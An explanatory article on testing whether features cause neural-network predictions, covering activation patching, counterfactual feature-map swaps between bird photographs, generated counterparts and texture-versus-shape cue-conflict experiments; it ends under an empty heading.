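# Testing whether a feature causes a neural network's prediction: swapping features, synthetic counterfactual data and silencing neurons

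## What it means for a feature to cause a prediction

A feature is a piece of information that a neural network could use in making a prediction, such as the stripes in a photograph of a zebra. Researchers can often find a feature inside a network easily, but to show that the prediction depends on it, they need an experiment that changes the feature, lets the rest of the computation run as before and records what happens to the output. The three main ways to do this are swapping a feature of one input for that of another, generating inputs that differ from the originals in only one property, and silencing the parts of the network that carry the feature.

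### Layers, units and two senses of "feature"

An image classifier takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a number, called a class score or logit, for each category it can predict, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". The category with the highest score is the prediction. The classifier computes these scores through a sequence of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous list. Each entry in a list is a unit, or neuron, and its value for a particular input is its activation. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, use the wider word "component" for anything that takes in a signal and gives out an activation, from one neuron to a whole layer. Training sets the numerical weights that connect the layers, and nobody assigns a meaning to any unit.

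In a convolutional network, a long-established design for images, a layer arranges its activations in a grid called a feature map. Each cell holds a vector of activations for one region of the image. A unit is one channel, meaning the same position in the vector across all cells. Transformers, the design behind current language models and many image models, instead keep one vector for each token, which is a fragment of text or a small square patch of an image.

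The word "feature" can mean a property of the input, such as stripes or a red background. Researchers usually call such a property a concept when people can name it. "Feature" can also mean a pattern in the activations, called an internal feature, which may be a single unit or a particular combination of many units. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) connects the two senses by defining a feature as a pattern in the input that a particular layer encodes. It models the layer's activation as a sum of fixed vectors, one for each feature, each multiplied by how strongly that feature's pattern is present.

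Other definitions differ on whether a feature must affect behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count a structure in the activations as a feature only if it both predicts a concept and affects the behaviour that goes with it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "feature" for any subspace of a layer's representation and leave its meaning and role to be determined by experiment. The looser definition is better here, because testing whether a feature has an effect makes little sense if the definition already requires one. Many single units respond to several concepts that look unrelated to people, as Barez and colleagues note, so intervening on one unit may disturb more than the concept of interest.

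### Information that a network holds without using it

Researchers usually find a feature with a probe, a small separate classifier trained to predict a property from a layer's activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the property is decodable from that layer. But the probe bypasses the network's later layers, so its accuracy doesn't show what those layers do with the property.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes three whole numbers i, j and k, and its three hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights on these units are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is i + j + k, and setting the first and third units to any values leaves it unchanged. A probe still recovers i + j perfectly from the first unit and k perfectly from the third, which could lead someone to conclude wrongly that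 the network first adds i to j and then adds k.

Trained networks show the same mismatch. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied an image transformer trained to count black squares and rectangles. They trained probes to predict the count from individual tokens, and separately copied a token's activations from one image's run into another's. In the final layers, probes on tokens that covered an object predicted the total count with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those tokens did not change the model's prediction. In the middle layers, probes predicted the count poorly from object tokens, but copying one of these tokens from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, even though it replaced a token that already covered an object. How well a token encoded the count therefore did not show whether it affected the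 prediction. The study used one model, synthetic images and 20 image pairs, so it establishes that the mismatch occurs but not how common it is.

Similarly, in older work on photographs, AlexNet, a convolutional classifier from 2012, tended to follow texture rather than shape when the two conflicted. Yet *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that linear classifiers could decode shape from AlexNet's convolutional layers with 77.9% accuracy, against 65.6% for texture, so shape was easier to decode even though it had less influence on the decision.

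However, features that a probe relies on can affect the prediction even when they are not the ones that affect it most. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a language model's activations into about 16,000 features. They compared the features weighted most heavily in a truth probe with those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive, and found that only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Silencing the shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random features. When they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2% of the answers and the probe-only features 8.5%, while random features still flipped 1%.

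Correlations in the data can lead to a related mistake. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) imagine a set of photographs in which the presence of cars and bicycles has a correlation of 0.8, and a classifier that can recognise bicycles without relying on the cars. Editing out the cars would leave the bicycle score almost unchanged, but a method that only finds concepts that accompany the prediction could still give "car" as the explanation. This mistake is due to confounding, in which one property appears to have an effect that belongs to another.

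### A trained network as a causal model

Separating causes from correlations is hard in medicine or economics because nobody can rerun the same patient or the same year with one thing changed. Anyone who has a neural network's weights can do this with the network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes the situation as almost the reverse of ordinary causal research. The researcher has the complete causal structure, down to the last parameter, and can set any variable and read all the others. But there are a huge number of variables, and they have no obvious meaning.

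The formal tool is the structural causal model, a set of variables together with a function for each that computes its value from other variables. Only the external variables have no such function, since their values come from outside. In a neural network the input is external and the layers supply the functions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network this way:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

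Here X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are hidden activations and Y is the output. An intervention, written do(H₂ = h), replaces the function that normally computes H₂ with the constant h. The other functions stay the same, and everything downstream of H₂ is recomputed using h. Intervening is different from selecting the inputs for which H₂ happens to equal h, because those inputs may have other things in common. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019), an early treatment of networks as causal models, relies on the same fact at the input, where setting one neuron does not change the distribution of the others.

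*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a numerical example. A small network computes a logical function and answers "true" when its output is above zero. For one input, a hidden unit has an activation of −0.34 and the network's output is −1.2, so the answer is "false". Changing that unit's activation to 1.34 while keeping the input the same raises the output to 0.48, and the answer becomes "true".

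The causal effect on one input x is the difference between the output with the intervention and the output without it:

effect on x = Y(x | do(H = h)) − Y(x)

McGrath and colleagues call this the total effect, since everything downstream may respond. They separate it from the direct effect, for which the researcher holds all other variables at their old values. Either number is exact for an ordinary network, because the same input and the same intervention always give the same output. Chance enters only when researchers draw a sample of inputs and average over it. The average effect compares two settings of a variable:

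average effect = E[Y | do(X = x)] − E[Y | do(X = x\*)]

where E stands for the mean over inputs and x\* is a baseline value. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) defines the average effect of an input feature in this form. An average can conceal a good deal. A feature that raises a score by 2 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other half has an average effect of zero.

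Setting an activation to a chosen value, do(H = h), takes a line or two of code. Intervening on a concept such as "striped" is harder because the concept is not a variable of the network, so the researcher has to change the picture. Goyal and colleagues state that this assumes one concept can be changed while all the others stay the same, and that the assumption can fail when concepts exclude each other.

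### Four ways to take the stripes off a zebra

Consider an invented classifier with the zebra score

s = 3a + b − 2

where a is the activation for stripes and b the activation for horse shape. It answers "zebra" when s is above zero. A photograph of a zebra gives a = b = 1 and so s = 2. A researcher who wants to know what the stripes contribute could intervene in any of these ways:

| Intervention on the zebra photograph | a | b | s | Change in s |
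|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
| Silence a by setting it to zero | 0 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Silence a by setting it to the dataset mean | 0.2 | 1 | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| Swap in the value of a from a horse photograph | 0.1 | 1 | −0.7 | −2.7 |
| Edit the image to remove the stripes | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.9 | −2.9 |

All four numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Replacing the activation with zero measures how much the stripes contribute compared with no activation. Using the mean instead compares them with an average picture, which contains a little striping. The swap measures the difference between this zebra and that horse, so a different horse would give a different number. In the last row, the editing software repainted the coat but also slightly damaged the outline, so 0.2 of the drop comes from the change in shape, which the score alone does not show.

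Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, find replacing an activation with its mean slightly more principled than replacing it with zero, because zero has no special meaning in a real network. (Zero may also be a value that the later layers never receive on natural inputs.) They prefer swapping in the activation from another input to both, because a swap changes only what differs between the two inputs. For example, swapping activations from "The Louvre is in" into the run on "The Colosseum is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the kind of statement the same.

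The same selectivity limits what a swap can find. A horse photograph also has b = 1, so swapping its shape activation into the zebra's run changes nothing, although horse shape contributes a full point to the score. If the researcher had taken a from another striped animal with a = 0.9, the stripes would have seemed to contribute 0.3. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a swap also deletes one thing and inserts another in the same step. The paper shows that image classifiers can encode the absence of a concept, so that the score for one breed of dog rises partly because the snout of a different breed is missing. When a swap lowers such a score, it is hard to tell whether removing the old content or adding the new content caused the drop.

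### Necessity and sufficiency

Removing a feature tests whether it is necessary for a prediction, meaning that the prediction disappears without it. Inserting the feature tests whether it is sufficient, meaning that its presence alone produces the prediction. In the zebra classifier, stripes are both necessary and sufficient. Removing them from the zebra photograph lowers the score to −1, and adding them to a picture with neither stripes nor horse shape raises the score from −2 to 1, so the classifier would label a striped sofa a zebra. Horse shape is neither necessary nor sufficient, since a zebra without it still scores 1 and a horse shape without stripes scores −1.

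Changing the constant in the formula changes which properties are necessary or sufficient, even if the weights on a and b stay the same. With s = 3a + b − 3.5, each property is necessary but neither is sufficient by itself. With s = 3a + b − 0.5, each is sufficient by itself and neither is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these cases as AND and OR circuits and conclude that removing components one at a time finds both inputs of an AND but misses both inputs of an OR, while inserting them one at a time does the opposite.

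Cirillo and colleagues tested insertion in an image transformer that classifies sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. While the network processed a recording of rain, they replaced the output of one module in its first block with that module's output for a vacuum cleaner. The vacuum-cleaner score rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the prediction changed. Replacing only the corresponding module's output in the second or third block also changed the prediction, so each of the three is sufficient in this setting. These insertions don't show whether the network could still recognise a vacuum cleaner with one of the modules silenced. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that inserting a component can flip a decision that no single removal would flip, because other components are redundant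 with it.

Researchers do not always observe this difference in their published claims. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. In one common pattern, a paper reported an insertion or silencing result as "the" circuit for a behaviour. The share is only a rough estimate, because this was a pilot study and it relied on judging what verbs such as "encodes" imply.

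### Measuring an effect and searching for the smallest change

A researcher can also choose an outcome and search for the smallest change that produces it, rather than choose a feature and measure its effect. This is the usual aim of a counterfactual explanation. For the zebra photograph and the original formula, the score reaches zero when a falls to one third, so removing a little over two thirds of the stripes flips the prediction. If the search can alter both activations and minimizes the straight-line distance, the result is a = 0.4 and b = 0.8. This solution changes horse shape as well, although no change to horse shape alone between 0 and 1 could flip the prediction. If "smallest" means the fewest altered features, only the stripes change.

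The two procedures can also give conflicting results about whether a feature matters. With s = 3a + b − 0.5, silencing the zebra's stripes still lowers the score by 3, but only to 0.5, which doesn't flip the prediction. A search that may reduce only the stripes therefore finds no counterfactual. Whether a large effect flips the prediction depends on how close the input was to the decision boundary.

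When a search finds a change in activations that flips a prediction, the result holds only for the input tested. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a prompt that got a language model to comply with a harmful request. A researcher can look for a change in activations that would have made the model refuse, but finding one does not show, without further assumptions, that the same change would work on other prompts. Ordinary experiments also do not identify the smallest set of components that can produce a behaviour. If researchers corrupt everything outside a chosen group of components and the behaviour survives, they have shown that the group is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that such work typically does not claim that a smaller group would fail.

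## Swapping parts of the feature map between two bird photographs

One way to search for the smallest change that flips a prediction is to swap regions between two photographs. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) did this in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* with a classifier for 200 species of bird. In one example, they took a photograph that the classifier labels "crested auklet" (the query image) and a photograph of a red-faced cormorant (the distractor image). They then looked for the fewest regions of the query image that they had to replace with regions of the distractor image to change the prediction to "red-faced cormorant". The most effective single swap replaced the auklet's beak with the cormorant's.

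### Editing the map instead of the picture

The swaps take place in the feature map, not in the pixels. Goyal and colleagues split the network into two parts. The extractor f turns an image I into a feature map f(I), and the classifier g turns a feature map into a log-probability for each class. Their bird classifier is VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, and they split it after the last convolutional layer, where the map has 7 × 7 cells with 512 activations in each. Written out as a table, f(I) has 49 rows, one for each cell. The edited map is

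f(I\*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

where I is the query image and I′ the distractor image. The gate a is a list of 49 zeros and ones, with a one for each query cell to replace. The permutation matrix P reorders the distractor's cells, so that any of them can go to any position. The symbol ∘ means that each entry of a (or of 1 − a) multiplies the whole row for its cell.

Suppose each map had only four cells, with one activation per cell. The query's activations are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the distractor's are 5, 6, 7 and 8. To replace the query's first cell with the distractor's fourth, P moves the 8 to the front and a is (1, 0, 0, 0). The edited map is then 8, 2, 3, 4. The classifier g runs on this map as it would on any other, so the change in its output is the causal effect of the swap. The method never produces a picture I\*, despite the notation. The published figures show one bird's region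 pasted onto the other, but only as an illustration, and the classifier never received those composites.

### Searching for the fewest swaps

Replacing all 49 cells would always work, because the edited map would then be the distractor's own cells. Goyal and colleagues therefore ask for the smallest number of replacements:

minimise a₁ + a₂ + … + a₄₉ over a and P, such that g predicts the distractor class for f(I\*)

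Checking every combination of swaps is impractical. A single swap can put any of 49 distractor cells in any of 49 positions, which gives 49 × 49 = 2,401 candidates. Two swaps give about 2.8 million candidates, and three give about 2 billion.

The main method, a greedy search, tries all 2,401 single swaps, keeps the one that gives the distractor class the highest log-probability, and repeats this on the edited map until the prediction changes. The extractor needs to run only once on each photograph, and only g runs again for each candidate swap. Even so, a change that takes seven swaps requires nearly 17,000 runs of g.

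A greedy search can miss the smallest set of swaps. If two parts raise the distractor class's score only in combination, the search may swap other cells first. The number of swaps it finds is therefore an upper limit on the true minimum.

For larger maps, Goyal and colleagues solve a continuous version of the problem instead of trying every candidate swap. The gate becomes 49 non-negative weights that sum to one, and each row of P becomes a similar set of weights over the distractor's cells, so a query cell can receive a blend of them. Gradient ascent repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the distractor class's score, and a penalty on spread-out weights pushes the result towards a single swap. On the birds, this method matched the exhaustive search's solution in 79.98% of cases. On average, the distractor class reached 92% of the probability that the best swap would have given it.

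### Results on shapes, digits and birds

In one test, the correct swap was known in advance. Each image was a 3 × 3 grid with a circle, square or triangle in one position, and the label was the shape. The only sensible swap replaces the cell that holds the query's shape with the cell that holds the distractor's shape, and the search found it every time. This confirms that the procedure works when the relevant information is in a single cell, as it seldom is in photographs.

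On handwritten digits, where the map has 4 × 4 cells, the prediction changed after 2.67 swaps on average. To turn one query digit into a 4, for example, the search copied the left-hand stroke of the distractor's 4 into an empty part of the query. Characters from a Sanskrit alphabet needed 1.46 swaps. The bird photographs needed 7.4 swaps, about a seventh of the map, when the researchers picked the distractor class at random, and 5.3, about a ninth, when they picked a species with similar annotated attributes, such as wing colour.

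The answer also depends on which alternative the researcher asks about. Goyal and colleagues compared which query cell the search chose first when they used different distractor images. The choice agreed in 78% of cases when the distractors came from the same species and in 42% when they came from different species. Lower agreement across species is expected if the method works, since the parts that separate an auklet from a cormorant may not separate it from a gull. The 78% agreement within a species suggests that the location doesn't depend much on the particular photograph. But this figure covers only the cell that the search removes, and the cell it inserts may still differ between distractors.

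In 97% of the chosen pairs, both cells lay on the birds. The search also gave plausible explanations for some of the classifier's mistakes. For example, the classifier had labelled a red-winged blackbird as a bronzed cowbird in a photograph that hardly showed the red patch on its wing. The best swap towards the correct species copied in a red patch from another photograph.

### Teaching people to tell birds apart

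Goyal and colleagues also tested whether seeing the swaps helped people learn to distinguish two bird species. They recruited 26 graduate students in machine learning, who trained on nine photographs and then took a test with five photographs. After a wrong answer in training, one group saw the two regions that the search had paired. A second group saw a heat map from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions most important for the predicted class without comparing it with an alternative. The third group learned only that the answer was wrong.

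Mean test accuracy was 78.77% with the swaps, 74.29% with Grad-CAM and 71.09% with no explanation. The test had five photographs, so the lead over Grad-CAM is less than a quarter of a question per person. The paper gives a confidence level of 87% for the difference from no explanation and 51% for the difference from Grad-CAM. Both are below the usual standard of 95%, and the second is hardly evidence of a difference. Nine people without a background in machine learning also scored higher with the swaps (72.4%) than without (61.7%), but this is a very small group.

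Even a clear benefit would show only that the highlighted regions help people tell two species apart. A field guide can do that too, and it has no connection to what a classifier depends on. The evidence about the classifier comes from the change in its output after the swap.

### What a swapped cell contains

The search sometimes makes swaps that look senseless to people. In one bird photograph, it replaced the head with the distractor's long legs. Goyal and colleagues suggest that this swap may have been a way to turn the bird's shape around, but a simpler explanation is that the objective does not reward matching parts.

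This is easiest to see in a network that averages its cells and then applies a linear formula, as the ResNet-50 architecture does at its end. If w is the list of weights for the distractor class, replacing query cell i with distractor cell j changes the score of that class by

(w · f(I′)ⱼ − w · f(I)ᵢ) / 49

where f(I)ᵢ and f(I′)ⱼ are the activations of the two cells. The first term depends only on the inserted cell and the second only on the removed cell. Whether the cells show the same part of a bird makes no difference, so a leg with strong evidence for "cormorant" beats a head with weaker evidence. VGG-16 has further layers after the split that can respond to position, but its objective doesn't ask for matching parts either.

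A second difficulty is that a cell contains information from far outside its own patch of the photograph. On an image 224 pixels wide, each of the 7 × 7 cells corresponds to a patch 32 pixels wide, but its activations can depend on every pixel in its receptive field, which grows with each layer. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, give a receptive field width of 212 pixels for VGG-16, which covers about 90% of the picture's area for a cell in the centre. For ResNet-50 they give 299 pixels, which is wider than the whole image. Pixels near the centre of the field usually matter most, but swapping a beak can still move information from outside the box drawn around it. When Vandenhende and colleagues split ResNet-50 at a slightly earlier layer, where the fields are smaller, the average number of swaps on birds fell from 8.0 to 3.2, so the count depends partly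 on where the researcher splits the network.

Recent work has measured how the effect of swapping a region changes with depth. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, used classifiers that rely on a misleading cue, such as a water background that usually accompanies waterbirds. For each photograph they made a copy without the cue. They then ran both versions and, at one layer at a time, replaced the cells over the cue with the corresponding cells from the copy. Their measure of success is

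W = (fall in the class score after the swap) / (fall in the class score after removing the cue from the image)

If removing the background lowers a score by 4 and the swap lowers it by only 1, W is 0.25. W was high in early layers, but in 86% to 93% of cases, depending on the data and the network, it later fell below a chosen threshold and stayed there for several layers. The typical point was between 57% and 66% of the way through the network. By then the cue's influence had spread to cells outside its original location, so replacing the original cells no longer removed that influence. Huang and Chang saw something similar in their counting transformer, where inserting the token of an additional object raised the count from 1 to 2 only in early layers.

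Both results matter for the bird experiment, which swaps cells at the end of the convolutional layers. If replacing the cell over a beak has no effect there, the beak may still matter, because other cells may already contain the same information. If the swap changes the prediction, the inserted cell may have contained evidence from the rest of the distractor bird as well as from its beak. The depth at which this becomes a serious problem could differ for birds, because some of the cues Wang and Lu removed were whole backgrounds, and they chose data in which the cue was unusually influential.

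The wide receptive fields also mean that the edited map may not correspond to any possible picture. Neighbouring cells depend on almost the same pixels, so in any real photograph their activations are consistent. After a swap, one cell encodes a cormorant while the cells around it encode an auklet. The classifier g still returns an exact number for this map, but the map may be off-distribution, meaning unlike any map that natural images produce.

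### Requiring the parts to match

Vandenhende and colleagues tried to prevent swaps such as a leg for a head. They used a second network, trained without labels, whose activations tend to be similar for the same part on different birds. From the similarity of two cells in this second network they compute the probability that distractor cell j is the match for query cell i:

m(i, j) = exp(uᵢ · u′ⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢ · u′ₖ / τ)

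Here uᵢ and u′ⱼ are the second network's activations for the two cells, the sum runs over all the distractor's cells, and a small value of τ (0.1 in the experiments) concentrates the probability on the closest matches. The search then maximises

log(probability of the distractor class) + λ log m(i, j)

with λ = 0.4, so it accepts a slightly less effective swap if the parts match better. The second network affects only the choice of swap, while the original classifier still produces every prediction.

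They also let the search draw on several photographs of the distractor species, because a single photograph may not show the part that matters. This makes the search about ten times slower, so they first keep only the 10% of cell pairs that match best, which cuts the time per image from 10.8 seconds to 1.15.

They reran the original method with VGG-16 on the same collection of bird photographs and added the changes one at a time:

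| Search on the bird photographs | Swaps that join the same part | Swaps until the prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| One distractor, no matching (the 2019 method) | 8.3% | 5.5 |
| One distractor, with matching | 22.0% | 6.8 |
| Several distractors, no matching | 13.8% | 3.5 |
| Several distractors, with matching | 36.0% | 3.8 |
| The same, after discarding poor matches | 35.3% | 3.9 |

The first figure is lower than the 20% that Goyal and colleagues reported, though the two papers may define "same part" differently. The measure is also strict because it relies on one marked point for each part. Two cells that both show a wing fail the test if the marked point lies just across a cell's border.

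Matching makes the explanations larger, raising the number of swaps from 5.5 to 6.8 with one distractor and from 3.5 to 3.8 with several. The overall fall from 5.5 swaps to 3.9 comes entirely from the wider choice of photographs. On dogs, the full method needed slightly more swaps than the original, 6.6 against 6.3.

There is a trade-off between making an explanation readable and finding the smallest change that flips the classifier's prediction. If a classifier responds most strongly when a leg replaces a head, a search that avoids such swaps will miss this. But the odd swap may result from the artificial map and have no counterpart in any photograph. Counting swaps cannot distinguish these cases, so a researcher would have to edit the birds in the photographs and see whether the prediction changes in the same way.

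Vandenhende and colleagues also ran a larger teaching study, with 25 crowd workers and 155 pairs of species. The workers saw only the paired regions, with the rest of each photograph blurred, and then classified new birds. For randomly chosen photographs, they classified 80.5% correctly with the matched swaps and 76.7% with the original swaps. A second comparison gave 82.1% against 64.3%, but it used photographs the researchers had chosen because their own method matched parts better on them. That comparison supports the claim that matching parts helps learners, but it overstates the typical advantage.

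In *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) keep the edit formula and narrow the search further. They mark the animal in each photograph with image-segmentation software, then search for swaps only among the cells that lie on it, starting with those an attribution map rates most important. With ResNet-50 on the birds, they report an average of 3.0 swaps, compared with 3.2 for the matching method and 3.5 for the original. Their figures for the older methods mostly repeat those of Vandenhende and colleagues, so the comparison is not an independent retest.

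Restricting swaps to the animal prevents the search from revealing that a classifier relies on the background. Wang and Lu report that, on the waterbird data, ordinarily trained classifiers were right 96.8% of the time on average, but only 75.8% of the time on the worst combination of bird and background. A search confined to the bird would still explain these classifiers' predictions in terms of wings and beaks. The original search could choose from the whole picture, so its 97% rate of selecting the bird is informative.

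In *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) also apply swaps to a classifier's mistakes, starting from a misclassified photograph and 20 correctly classified ones. They rank the cells of the misclassified photograph's feature map by their contribution to the wrong answer, measured by how far the prediction falls when the map is dampened around each cell. They then replace the highest-ranked cell with a similar one from the correctly classified photographs, favouring replacements that raise the score for the correct class, and repeat this until the classifier gives the right answer. In one case, the classifier had mistaken a cactus wren for a roadrunner, and they attributed the wrong answer to the head and the correction to the area around the feet. The new cells were sufficient to correct the prediction, but this does not show that unclear feet caused the mistake,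 since a different set of replacements might have worked as well.

### Copying from a generated counterpart

Many of these problems arise because the two photographs show different birds in different poses. Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, instead take the replacement from a generated version of the same image. They argue that copying features from a second real image produces more artefacts. They train a cycle-GAN, a pair of image generators that translate between two classes, one in each direction, to turn an image of class A into a counterpart of class B. The layout, lighting and background should stay roughly the same. They keep the counterpart only if the classifier gives it a probability of at least 0.8 for class B.

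Next they copy pixels from the original into the same positions in the counterpart, and look for a small region that restores the answer "class A". Formally, they choose the mask m that minimises

size of m − increase in the probability of class A

and they smooth the mask's edges to avoid visible seams. Because the copying happens in the pixels, the whole network processes the mixed image. The region therefore means what it appears to mean, without the hidden spread of a late feature map, and every copied part goes back to its own place.

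One test used electron-microscope images of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, in the brain of a fruit fly. A classifier can tell from such an image which chemical messenger the synapse releases, but human experts cannot, so nobody could judge the explanations by eye. Eckstein and colleagues instead scored them by how quickly the original class's probability rose as the copied region grew, with 1 as the best possible score. An attribution method called DeepLift scored 0.79 when it compared the original with its counterpart, and 0.43 when it had only the original and its usual blank reference image. Randomly chosen regions scored 0.41, so the standard version of DeepLift was barely better than random choice. Grad-CAM, another attribution method, scored 0.28, which is worse than random.

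The scoring favours methods that receive the counterpart as input, since the test copies pixels into that same counterpart. On handwritten digits, simply copying the pixels that differed most between the two images scored 0.84, as high as the best attribution method. On the synapses, the same approach scored only 0.63, so attribution did contribute something there.

The approach is hard to extend to many classes because it needs one cycle-GAN for each pair, or 19,900 for 200 bird species. It also works only when the classes look fairly similar, and Eckstein and colleagues don't expect a useful translation from a mouse to a tree. Images whose translation fails drop out of the analysis, which may bias the results. A generator can also leave unchanged some features that differ between two classes, and those features cannot appear in any explanation.

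Another way to avoid a second photograph is to insert a concept directly into the feature map. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) describes a method that learns a direction in a layer's activations for each concept. In one example, a ResNet-18 classified a street scene as "driveway" with 69% confidence. Replacing the "road" content of the cells with the direction for "building" changed the answer to "apartment building" with 22% confidence. The replacement didn't come from a particular image, so the choice of a distractor image can't affect the result. However, the result still depends on whether the learned direction represents only buildings, which a single changed prediction cannot show.

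## Giving an object another object's texture, or removing its texture

Texture covers a whole object, as fur covers a cat, so researchers can't test whether a classifier depends on it by swapping a single region, as they can with a beak. They have to alter the whole image. Some give an object the texture of a different category and record which category the classifier chooses. Others weaken the texture and count how often the classifier still gets the right answer. Tests with conflicting textures led to a widely held view that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, recognise objects mainly by texture. Tests that weaken texture have since produced evidence both for and against this view.

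### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tested networks on black silhouettes and drawings of objects' edges, which have no texture. The networks did much worse on these than people did. But networks trained on photographs tend to fail on images that don't look like photographs, so the result didn't show that they needed texture in particular. The researchers therefore made hybrid images, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another and look more natural than silhouettes.

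They made the hybrids by style transfer. This method takes a content image, such as a photograph of a cat, and a style image, such as a close-up of elephant skin. It then adjusts the pixels of a third image until two things hold inside a convolutional network: the third image's feature map resembles the cat's, and its texture statistics match those of the elephant skin. The usual statistic is the Gram matrix,

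G(c, d) = Σᵢ F(i, c) · F(i, d)

where F(i, c) is the activation of unit c in cell i of the feature map and the sum runs over all cells. An entry is large when two units tend to be active in the same cells. Because the sum ignores where those cells are, the matrix records which patterns occur together but not their position. Style transfer therefore spreads the elephant skin over the whole picture, including the background.

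Geirhos and colleagues made hybrid images from 160 photographs of objects on a white background and 48 texture images, from 16 everyday categories. Bottles and other manufactured objects have no distinctive surface, so their texture images showed many of the same object side by side. All four tested networks classified every source image correctly. The researchers made five hybrids for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in total, and left out the 80 in which both categories were the same.

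Ten people saw each hybrid for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. For the networks, the researchers grouped the 1,000 ImageNet categories into the same 16. The score counts only the answers that match one of the two source categories:

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape share of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet (another early convolutional network), 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50, for example, classified the cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence. When the researchers told another group of people to ignore the shapes and answer by texture, the group still showed a substantial preference for shape.

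Networks may rely on texture because it is often enough for the task. Geirhos and colleagues report that a network restricted to patches of 9 × 9 pixels still had the correct category among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. They also trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which each photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicates the category. This network's shape share was 81%, compared with 22% after training on the original photographs. The architecture can therefore learn to rely more on shape than on texture, and the usual reliance on texture depends on the training data.

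### Changing the result without changing the network

The shape share also depends heavily on how the hybrids look. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, first used fully controlled artificial images made from three shapes, three textures and four colours. They trained small networks on categories defined by pairs of these features, such as a plus sign with a blue circle, and tested them on pairs that mixed features from different categories. The networks tended to follow whichever feature covered more pixels. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences reversed. They found no general preference for texture, shape or colour.

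They then edited the hybrids of Geirhos and colleagues and showed them to an ordinary ResNet-50 without retraining it. Replacing the textured background with white raised the shape share from 21.4% to 66.3%. Some of the rise may have occurred because white makes the outline stand out more, since the share was only 55.2% with a landscape background. Shrinking the object on the white background raised the share further. Wolff and Wolff had predicted this because shrinking an object to half its width leaves a quarter of the textured area but half the contour length, which doubles the contour per unit of texture.

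Multiplying their shares by the proportion of hybrids that received either a shape or a texture answer gives the answers as a percentage of all hybrids:

| Hybrids shown to the same ResNet-50 | Shape share | Shape answers, of all hybrids | Texture answers, of all hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14% | 52% |
| White background | 66.3% | 44% | 22% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% |
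| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% |

Between the last two rows the shape share rises slightly, although the network recognises the shape in fewer images. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the score for this reason. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same shape share as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They also object to restricting the answers to 16 categories. When convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000, on average 4% of their answers matched the shape and 21% the texture, so about three quarters matched neither.

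Many of the hybrids are hard for people too. Kim and colleagues asked 88 participants to identify the shape in some images and the texture in others. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the participants' agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. People may therefore have followed shape in the original experiment partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was.

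In their replacement test, each image shows a shape or a texture nearly by itself. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the original hybrids. The balanced result partly reflects how they chose the categories. They picked ten with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures, and made sure that networks could recognise both. The result therefore doesn't measure how informative shape and texture are in ordinary photographs.

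### Preference and reliance

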